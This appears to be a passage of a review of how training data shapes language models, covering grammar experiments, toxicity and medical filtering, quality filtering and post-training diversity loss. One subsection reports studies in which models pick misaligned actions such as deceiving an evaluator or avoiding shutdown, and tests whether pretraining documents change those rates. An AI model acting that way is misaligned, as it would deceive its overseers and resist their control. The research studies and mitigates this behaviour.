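*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) concludes that preemption explains most of language models' preference for conventional sentences over unconventional ones. The researchers tested 14 models on 120 combinations of verbs and constructions, and measured the gap in probability between the conventional sentence and the unconventional one. They also compared 20 verbs that have a single dominant alternative to the unconventional form with 20 equally frequent verbs that don't. For LLaMA-2 7B, the gap averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 for the others. Entrenchment alone would predict similar gaps. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on text that tripled the frequency of the conventional form, the gap grew by 0.73 bits.

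The gap can also grow because the conventional sentence has become more probable, even if the unconventional one has become no less probable. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) raise this objection in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. They add that fine-tuning starts with a model that may already avoid the unconventional form, so it reveals little about how the model learned to avoid it.

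Wang and colleagues trained models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed sentences like "made the baby laugh" from one copy of the corpus and an equal number of the verb's other uses from another copy. They measured only the probability that the models assigned to ungrammatical sentences such as "Tommy laughed Mary".

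Preemption predicts that a wrong sentence such as "laughed the baby" will become more probable when its competitor, "made the baby laugh", is absent from the training text. For most verbs it became less probable. The models apparently treated the competitor as evidence for the wrong sentence, perhaps because verbs such as "boil" allow both patterns. Changes during training support this interpretation, since after a model trained on a batch containing "made" with one of these verbs, its losses on the right and wrong sentences usually moved in the same direction. When the researchers removed all 7,452 such sentences, for every verb at once, they found a weak effect in the direction of preemption.

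With Guo and colleagues' measure, three of the six verbs would have seemed to show preemption in these same models. Guo and colleagues themselves consider training from scratch the stronger test of how such preferences develop. But the manipulation was small for some verbs, because the corpus had only 99 relevant sentences for "laugh" and 15 for "smile". The result may not hold for larger corpora or other constructions.

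### Rules for which children hear little evidence

The argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that children hear too little evidence to work out certain grammatical rules, so they must be born with some knowledge of syntax. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested four of the standard examples:

- Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" moves the verb of the main clause to the front, and not simply the first auxiliary verb.
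- Islands: "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong, because English does not allow a question word to come from inside some kinds of phrase.
- Binding: in "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word must match "girl" and not "boy".
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

The training sets contained 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, to approximate what children hear by the age of five. The researchers removed sentences that could settle which rule was right. These made up about 0.2% of sentences for questions and 0.07% for binding, and there were none for "wanna". The table gives the percentage of minimal pairs that models got right, where chance is 50%. The five-gram model is a simple statistical model that predicts each word from the four before it.

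| Rule | Transformer, 10M words, filtered | Transformer, 50M words, filtered | Transformer, 50M words, unfiltered | Five-gram model, 50M words, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56 | 54 | 54 | 57 |
| Islands | 68 | 72 | 76 | 61 |
| Binding | 53 | 65 | 62 | 43 |
| "Wanna" | 78 | 85 | 75 | 75 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the filtered transformers beat chance on all four rules, even with 10 million words. This is good evidence against the claim that a learner needs innate syntax to make any progress. But the five-gram model did slightly better than the transformers on questions and nearly as well on "wanna", although it cannot represent the structure of a long sentence. Familiar word sequences could therefore explain some of the transformers' success. The results for binding and islands are more convincing, because the transformers clearly outperformed the five-gram model.

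Restoring the direct evidence had no consistent effect. More text helped with some rules, but with 100 million unfiltered words the transformers got only 52% of the question pairs right. Children follow the question rule consistently from about age four and a half. Yang and colleagues also tried three changes to training that imitate possible human biases, such as a gradually lengthening memory. These changes improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently improve their results on the four rules.

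### Finding the evidence with influence functions

To find out which sentences served as indirect evidence, Misra and Mahowald had to guess and then retrain. Influence functions search the whole corpus instead. They estimate how a model's behaviour would change if its training text lacked a particular sentence. During training, each sentence pushes the model's parameters in some direction. If that push also makes the model favour the good sentences in a grammar test, the training sentence has a positive influence on that test. The estimate is:

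change in test measure without the sentence ≈ qᵀH⁻¹g ÷ N

Here g lists how the loss on the training sentence changes with each parameter, q lists the same for the test measure, and N is the number of training sentences. H describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, which comes to about 4.5 quadrillion entries for a model with 67 million parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

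Dai and colleagues used this method on 15 of the phenomena that Patil and colleagues had filtered. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and ranked every sentence by its influence on a set of minimal pairs. After setting aside the direct evidence, they treated the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence. They then retrained each model without these sentences and tested it on other minimal pairs.

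For every phenomenon and all five models, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The loss was also fairly specific to the phenomenon whose evidence was removed, with a median drop of 11.4 points on that phenomenon and 0.3 on any other.

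The influential sentences tended to resemble the test sentences more in structure than in vocabulary. For example, one test requires choosing between "themselves" and "itself" to match a subject that contains a relative clause. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" counted as indirect evidence because it uses the same kind of pronoun but has no relative clause.

The largest losses tended to be on phenomena the models had barely learned, including one on which they were only 31% accurate before the removal. The test pairs came from the same templates as the pairs used to find the sentences, so some of the loss may reflect those templates more than the grammar. Dai and colleagues did not check the 60,000 sentences by hand for direct evidence the filters had missed.

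Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions in cases where they knew the cause of a model's success. They trained models with and without the sentences containing a construction, then selected the minimal pairs that only the unfiltered model got right. The sentences removed from the other model's training text were presumably responsible for those successes, so influence functions should rank them among the most influential.

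For pairs such as "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", 86% of the ten most influential sentences contained the construction being tested when the best method was used with the largest model. For pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", the figure was 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself".

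The methods did worse on facts, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Researchers can therefore use influence scores to find sentences that may matter, but they still have to retrain the model to confirm it.

### Two corpora that teach different skills

Researchers can also control the text by training the same model designs on two whole corpora. Some pair old text with modern text to study the past, while Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, studied what models learn from a corpus's style. They compared the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose articles average about 1,080 words, with a newer version of BabyLM, which contains many short pieces of dialogue and averages under nine words per document. They used two training sizes for each corpus, 10 million and 37 million words.

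Neither corpus was better overall. BabyLM models did better on BLiMP's grammar pairs in all 20 comparisons, by 6 to 11 percentage points. Britannica models did better in 18 of 20 comparisons on entity tracking, which was tested with descriptions of objects moving between boxes and questions about what each box contained. The two groups scored about the same on a test of basic world knowledge, even though Britannica is an encyclopedia.

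The differences in entity tracking were much less stable than those in grammar. Among small models that also learned from the predictions of larger ones, Britannica led BabyLM by an average of 20 points with 10 million words and 5 points with 37 million. Without those predictions, Britannica led by 3 points in one 10-million-word training run and BabyLM led by 6 in another. BabyLM also produced 37% more tokens from the same number of words, but most of the pattern remained when its models were limited to the same amount of training as Britannica's.

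Long articles that stay on one subject may give a model more practice at keeping track of things. But the corpora also differ in age, vocabulary and genre, and two corpora are too few to separate these explanations. Anyone choosing between them by grammar score alone would have judged BabyLM better overall.

### From small models to large ones

Most of the models in these experiments were trained on about 100 million words or fewer, while current models are trained on trillions. The main objection to this research is that large models may learn differently.

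Failures in small models are weak evidence about large ones. GPT-4.1 understood "let alone", and GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, got 79% of Yang and colleagues' question pairs right. Success without direct evidence may not extrapolate to larger corpora either, even though they contain more indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues, who filtered up to 5.6 billion tokens, found that removing direct evidence often did more harm as training increased.

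The clearest example is words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative. When trained on 68 million tokens, the unfiltered model got 34% of pairs right and the filtered one 18%. With 5.6 billion tokens, the unfiltered model got 86% right and the filtered one 54%, which is about chance. On three of the four constructions, the filtered models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more scored at or below chance.

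This contradicts the earlier successes less directly than it may seem. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose constructions that seemed to depend on particular sentences, trained only once at each size, and had just 100 test pairs for words like "anymore". Removing evidence also can't lower a small model's score much if the model had barely learned the construction. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that indirect evidence will be enough for a larger model just because it was enough for a small one.

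Dai and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. But they also cite one which found that the most influential text for larger models shares less vocabulary with the test.

Constructions that are rare in these experiments also appear many times in a large model's training text. At the rate found in BabyLM, seven trillion words would contain about 170 million phrases like "a beautiful five days". A large model can learn the phrase directly, so filtering a small corpus cannot show how much it relies on indirect evidence. The experiments are more relevant to distinctions that are seldom explicit even in a huge corpus, such as whether the person who typed "It's fine" was hurt.

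## Experiments that filter or add harmful, low-quality or AI-related text

Before training, developers remove text they consider harmful or worthless, and they remove far more than the grammar experiments do. This often removes examples of one side of a distinction. A model trained only on polite text, for example, has little evidence of how abusive text differs from it. To measure the effect, researchers have trained models with and without toxic posts, medical text, stories about AI and low-quality web pages.

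### Toxic text and detoxification

Models trained without toxic passages are worse at detecting toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models are also harder to detoxify. They trained 1-billion-parameter models with the Olmo architecture on C4, which is nearly free of toxic text, plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the training text grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

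Their hypothesis concerned the directions that represent concepts in a model's internal states. A model has more concepts to represent than its states have dimensions, so the directions must overlap, and pushing the model along one of them also disturbs others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

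Here each v is a direction of length 1, so the value is 0 if a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. In a toy transformer with four-dimensional states and 12 patterns to learn, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones. Adding examples of the rare patterns lowered their entanglement towards the average. This complements Merullo and colleagues' finding that models represent frequently mentioned facts more linearly.

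Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of the 384 attention heads in the Olmo models, the components that combine information from different tokens. The probes classified statements from ToxiGen, a human-labeled dataset of statements about minority groups, as toxic or harmless. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data in training than with none, but more heads reached high accuracy. The number of accurate heads matters because the researchers steered the 30 most accurate ones, shifting their states away from toxicity while the model wrote.

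The table compares models whose training data contained no 4chan text with models whose training data contained 10%. An automatic tool scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit abuse. The loss is computed on ordinary web text and measures damage to general ability.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, 0% | ToxiGen, 10% | RTP, 0% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
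|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Request to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan wrote more toxic text than the clean model before any treatment, but less after every treatment in the table. Under stronger steering, part of this advantage came with a larger increase in loss than the clean model had at the same setting. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one raised loss by about the same amount, and at those settings the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RTP. The clearest result comes from weak steering,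 which made the 4chan model less toxic on both tests than medium steering made the clean one, with a smaller increase in loss.

Adding more toxic text stopped helping at about 10% of the training data. Beyond that share, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean model. DPO worked best at 10 to 15%. Toxic text helped supervised fine-tuning little at any share, with a ToxiGen score of 39.3 for the clean model and 37.5 at best. Under strong steering, adversarial prompts succeeded in 46% of 200 cases with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

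4chan differs from C4 in slang and subject as well as toxicity, so the experiment doesn't establish that the toxicity itself helped. The 10% figure comes from one model size, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own percentage.

### Removing medicine token by token

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Rathi and Radford removed medical content from FineWeb-Edu as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and models trained on the remaining text could still recognise medical text and learn to refuse medical questions.

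Their filter labels individual tokens, because a short passage in an unrelated document can teach a model something. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English pages. One version of the filter, loss masking, keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces each of those tokens with a placeholder. For comparison, the researchers trained models on text without the medical documents.

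The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one answered a health question by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models lost a little accuracy in biology and none in other subjects.

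A linear probe could still separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The loss-masked model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

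Rathi and Radford reconcile their results with those of Li and colleagues by pointing out that the two tasks differ. After token filtering, a model can recognise medical text as unfamiliar because it has never trained on words like "catheter" in a medical context. Recognising toxic text is harder because it mostly uses familiar words, so a model has to learn from examples how context changes their meaning. For example, "animals" is harmless in an article about a zoo but abusive in a post about refugees.

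If this is right, a filtered model should struggle to make distinctions within the subject it never learned. The researchers trained probes to tell tokens in neurology papers from tokens in infectious disease papers, and the filtered models did worse at this task than the unfiltered one. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody has run the same token filter on toxic text. A model that refuses whatever is unfamiliar might also refuse questions about other subjects it barely knows, and the tests would not have caught this.

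A developer who wants a model to decline a whole subject may therefore be able to remove that subject from the training text. This won't work if the model has to answer some questions on the subject and refuse others, or recognize when a familiar phrase is unkind.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Filtering can also target a model's expectations about itself. A base model told that it is an AI assistant predicts what such an assistant would do, and much of its evidence comes from science fiction and research on how AI could go wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this text makes models more likely to choose misaligned actions (those that go against their developers' intentions), such as deceiving an evaluator or avoiding shutdown.

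The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on unfiltered web text. For the second, a block list was used to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively. These made up about 9% of the pretraining text and were replaced with other documents. The last two were trained on unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems chose misaligned actions in high-stakes situations, and in the other's they chose aligned ones.

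Each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned option in each of 4,174 scenarios. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 scenarios, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per scenario. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, which would be 50% for random answers.

| Training text | Base model, covered scenarios | Base model, other scenarios | Post-trained, covered scenarios | Post-trained, other scenarios |
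|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned examples added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned examples added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it. The filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI in such situations, so it has little evidence for preferring either option. Its answers on a personality test were also closer to random than the other models', which fits this explanation.

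But the comparison favours the added documents, because the researchers wrote them for the test scenarios, while the block list removed all kinds of AI text. The improvement carried over to scenarios without matching documents, though these covered similar themes. Fiction about kind AI companions, which had little to do with those themes, helped much less. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their documents may have worked so well mainly because they were similar to the test. Adding aligned examples to filtered rather than unfiltered text lowered the base model's score on covered scenarios further, to 4%, but gave no clear benefit after post-training. The models with aligned examples also scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average on general benchmarks.

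Post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO, narrowed the gaps between models without closing them. The model that had read misaligned examples throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues connect this to Li and colleagues' finding that bad behaviour may be easier to correct if a model has learned to represent it. But timing seems to matter. When the researchers added the misaligned examples only in the last billion tokens before post-training, the base model chose misaligned actions 74% of the time, and post-training lowered this only to 46%. They trained one model per condition, so some of these differences could come from random variation between training runs.

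Later work found the effects less durable under other kinds of post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on these kinds of documents between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations like those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after training on reasoning. Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, now says the method is not a universal solution under the post-training that commercial models receive.

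A few contrary examples can be enough to reverse the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a 110-billion-parameter base model on 190 million tokens about an imaginary charter that tells AI dispatchers how to assign work to ships' crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when they replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

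The documents also did little to make the model follow rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. The same base model followed two such rules 53% of the time after training on documents about them, compared with 19% for a model without that training. The evidence on durability is mixed, though. Baines and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which the benefits of similar documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

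### The case for quality filtering

Most filtering aims to remove poor text, not harmful text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* explains why the pages that a quality classifier keeps don't closely resemble its reference set of good writing. An ideal classifier ranks a page by the ratio

probability of the page in the reference set ÷ probability of the page in the crawl

A page can score well because it is rare in the crawl, even if it is not very typical of the reference set. In experiments with 350-million-parameter models, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on school-science questions. But for most reference sets, the models got worse at predicting the reference text once filtering passed a certain strictness.

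The researchers divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As they tightened the filter, models steadily improved at predicting the top tenth and became much worse at predicting the bottom tenth, which resembled ordinary web pages. The filter had in effect also selected the highest-scoring part of the reference set, which happened to resemble the benchmarks.

This can make filtered text better for training than the reference set. To test the idea without running out of text, the researchers used the top 20% of a crawl as a new, very large reference set. They then filtered the crawl again with this set and kept the top 1%. A model trained on this 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the new reference set.

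Training on high-scoring pages does not generally make a model better at handling the pages that the filter discards than training on those discarded pages would. When the researchers made text messy by shuffling the tokens in some documents, a model trained on clean text predicted the messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself, possibly because clean text is easier to learn from. This did not happen consistently when they used the classifier's scores to measure quality.

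### The case against it

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that filtering helps mainly because developers lack the compute to train on everything. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, from a loose one that kept 50.4% of the tokens to DCLM-Baseline, a standard pipeline that kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as it helped.

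Training on the filtered versions gave lower loss when little computation was used, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions, given enough passes over the text. A 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of this reversal with most of the filters. The researchers measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic textbook-like documents. These resemble filtered text more than raw web pages, so the choice of test probably didn't favour the unfiltered sample.

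The unfiltered sample still did better when the researchers trained the DCLM-Baseline models on 100 million tokens. They ran this test to address a fairer objection, that 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million, far too few to train a large model.

Large models even benefited from seemingly useless text. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with their words in random order, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. After enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them at every amount except the largest. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris". The model did clearly worse only at predicting the first word of a document, when it has no evidence yet of whether the text is shuffled.

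Text that is wrong should do more harm than text that is merely bad. The researchers analyse this with a simple predictor that copies the proportions in similar training text. Suppose a share p of the relevant passages gives the right answer, and a filter keeps a fraction t of those passages and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share that is right after filtering is

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

Filtering raises the share of correct passages only if the filter keeps a larger fraction of the correct passages than of the wrong ones. If 80% of passages are correct and the filter keeps 60% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, the share rises to 89%. A strict filter that keeps 2% of the correct passages and 3% of the wrong ones lowers it to 73%. In a small check of four academic subjects, web documents supported the correct answer to a test question at least ten times as often as they contradicted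 it, so a filter would have few errors to remove. A good filter could still help a great deal in subjects where the web is mostly wrong.

The results for and against filtering are compatible because they apply to different amounts of text and computation. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* used filters that left enough text to train without repetition. Mohri and colleagues studied training in which text is scarce relative to computation, and even they expect filtering to remain useful for some time. They project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their crawl would start to beat training on the 13% kept by the RefinedWeb filter at around 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. This projection extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

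### Model sizes and training budgets

| Study | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 to 26 billion tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | About 20 tokens per parameter |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | About 550 billion tokens |
| Baines and colleagues | 4 to 110 billion | Up to 1 billion tokens, added to existing base models |
| *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* | Mostly 350 million, some 1.3 billion | Enough text to avoid repetition |
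| Mohri and colleagues | 15 million to 7 billion | Samples of 0.67 to 10 billion tokens, repeated |

The effect of scale depends on the kind of filtering. Removing a subject became more effective as models grew, while removing low-quality pages became less useful. The toxicity experiment used only one model size, so it can't show a trend. These trends may not hold for the largest models, which train on trillions of tokens. Rathi and Radford caution that a sufficiently capable model might learn a removed subject from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in a user's prompt.

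## What fine-tuning and preference training keep and erase

Preference training can hide a distinction that the base model drew. This can happen when raters favour a breezy reply whether or not the friend is hurt, even if their preference is slight.

Developers use post-training to remove wrong, rambling and abusive responses, so they want some narrowing. Output diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. When it drops, the model may be making fewer mistakes, it may have a stronger default that users can still override, or it may have lost the ability to answer in other ways.

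### The optimum of reward training

RLHF usually trains a model to maximise

expected reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

The first term favours answers that the reward model scores highly, and the second penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A larger β weakens the penalty. (Many papers write the penalty's coefficient itself as β, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) As Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, the best possible model multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward:

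new probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Any other model falls short of the maximum by its KL divergence from this optimum, divided by β. Reward training therefore moves a model towards a distribution, as pretraining does, but the distribution is a reweighted version of the base model's own. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum.

Suppose a question has two reasonable stances, the base model gives each 50%, and one stance's reward is 0.1 higher than the other's. The odds in favour of the higher-reward stance become exp(0.1β).

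| β | Favoured stance | Other stance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 73% | 27% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

A reward gap of 0.1 is small. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers the first of two answers with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap)), so a gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer one stance 52.5% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model would reproduce that split, but with β = 50 it would take the preferred stance almost every time.

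In the dinner example, suppose the base model suggests a breezy reply 60% of the time when the friend is unbothered and 20% of the time when the friend is hurt. If breezy replies have a reward 0.1 higher in both scenes, training with β = 50 raises these figures to 99.6% and 97.4%. In this idealised case, training keeps the distinction, because the odds of a breezy reply are still six times as high when the friend is unbothered, but a user would have to see hundreds of replies to notice it.

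*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any answer with a non-zero probability in the base model still has one at the optimum, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse. That conclusion holds only if collapse means that an answer disappears completely. With β = 100, the less favoured stance in the table would appear about once in 22,000 answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that models lose diversity because the optimum of the training objective is already narrow. Researchers often blame too little exploration or a poor choice of algorithm, but a better algorithm would only get closer to that optimum. The paper also shows that the optimum leaves the base model's preferences among equally rewarded answers unchanged. If an automatic check accepts two solutions and the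 base model makes one nine times as likely as the other, the ratio stays nine to one whatever the value of β, the weight on the KL penalty.

Without the KL penalty, even equal rewards may not preserve the ratio. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse training that simply maximises expected reward. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities then changes at the rate

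p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an answer's current probability and a is how far its reward exceeds the current average. When two answers are equally good and others are worse, the more probable one gains faster, which widens its lead and speeds up its gains. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable. But the drift slows as the worse answers disappear, because the average reward catches up with that of the good answers, so the theory doesn't establish how far a real training run will go.

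### Raters' preference for typical text

Two equally good answers may still get different rewards because raters like one style better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. They call this typicality bias and model it as

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

The estimates of α come from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to judge the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, another base model. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, so part of this preference may be for better writing.

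If the reward has this form, the optimum raises the base probability to a power:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(β × true quality), with γ = 1 + αβ

Among equally good answers, training therefore favours whichever was already most likely. If γ is 5, two equally good jokes with base probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 88% and 12%. This would happen even with a perfect reward model and a perfect algorithm, because the bias is in the ratings. The size of the effect is less certain. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, so their value of 0.57 cannot be inserted directly into the formula for a whole response.

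### Diversity at each stage of post-training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage at which a real model loses diversity. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released the model after every stage of three kinds of post-training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including arithmetic, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. They then used a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between these lists.

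The Think models learned from about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

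| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | – |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 | 93 |

Think lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct lost more at DPO. Instruct's −38 is a net change, because its fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62%, and training on the broader examples then restored some of the diversity. This suggests that the first round of fine-tuning had suppressed the diversity without destroying it. Instruct's different starting point also makes the two columns harder to compare.

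RL-Zero used no KL penalty and still kept 93% of the base model's diversity, so it showed little of the drift that Sinha and colleagues describe. Its variants were also much weaker than Think, answering 50 to 61% of grade-school arithmetic questions correctly, compared with Think's 93%.

Measuring word variety alone would not have revealed the loss of diversity in Think's stories. After post-training, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another measure, a set of 16 stories contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories before post-training and about 2.6 afterwards. The stories did improve, and a language model acting as judge preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

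Studies differ on which training stage reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that the stage responsible depends on the training examples. A narrow set of examples can also produce a recognisable pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern featuring the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

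Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, tested the effect of the examples directly by fine-tuning a 2.5-billion-parameter model on about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. The number of stories stayed the same, but the model's own stories were less varied when the training stories covered fewer topics.

Springer and colleagues also compared base and post-trained versions of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied ones. This reversal may occur because a larger model can fit its fine-tuning examples more closely. In the researchers' own models, a closer fit was associated with lower diversity.

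### Fewer mistakes and fewer right answers

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its answers also become less varied. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers by comparing the diversity of all answers with that of the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. In a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained among correct answers. The share was 57 to 64% in mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% in two coding tests. Most of the narrowing in code therefore came from removing mistakes, although a comparison of program structure suggested that Think's correct programs were also more alike than the base model's.

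The base model answered the arithmetic questions correctly in 56% of attempts. But when it had 16 attempts at each question, it answered at least 94% of the questions correctly at least once, about the same share as the post-trained models. Post-training made the model much more reliable on questions it could already sometimes answer.

This reliability leaves less to gain from sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Doing so raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it made every model worse, because the models had converged on the misconception. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which often improves a model's first attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. In that case,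 the narrowing has left the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before.

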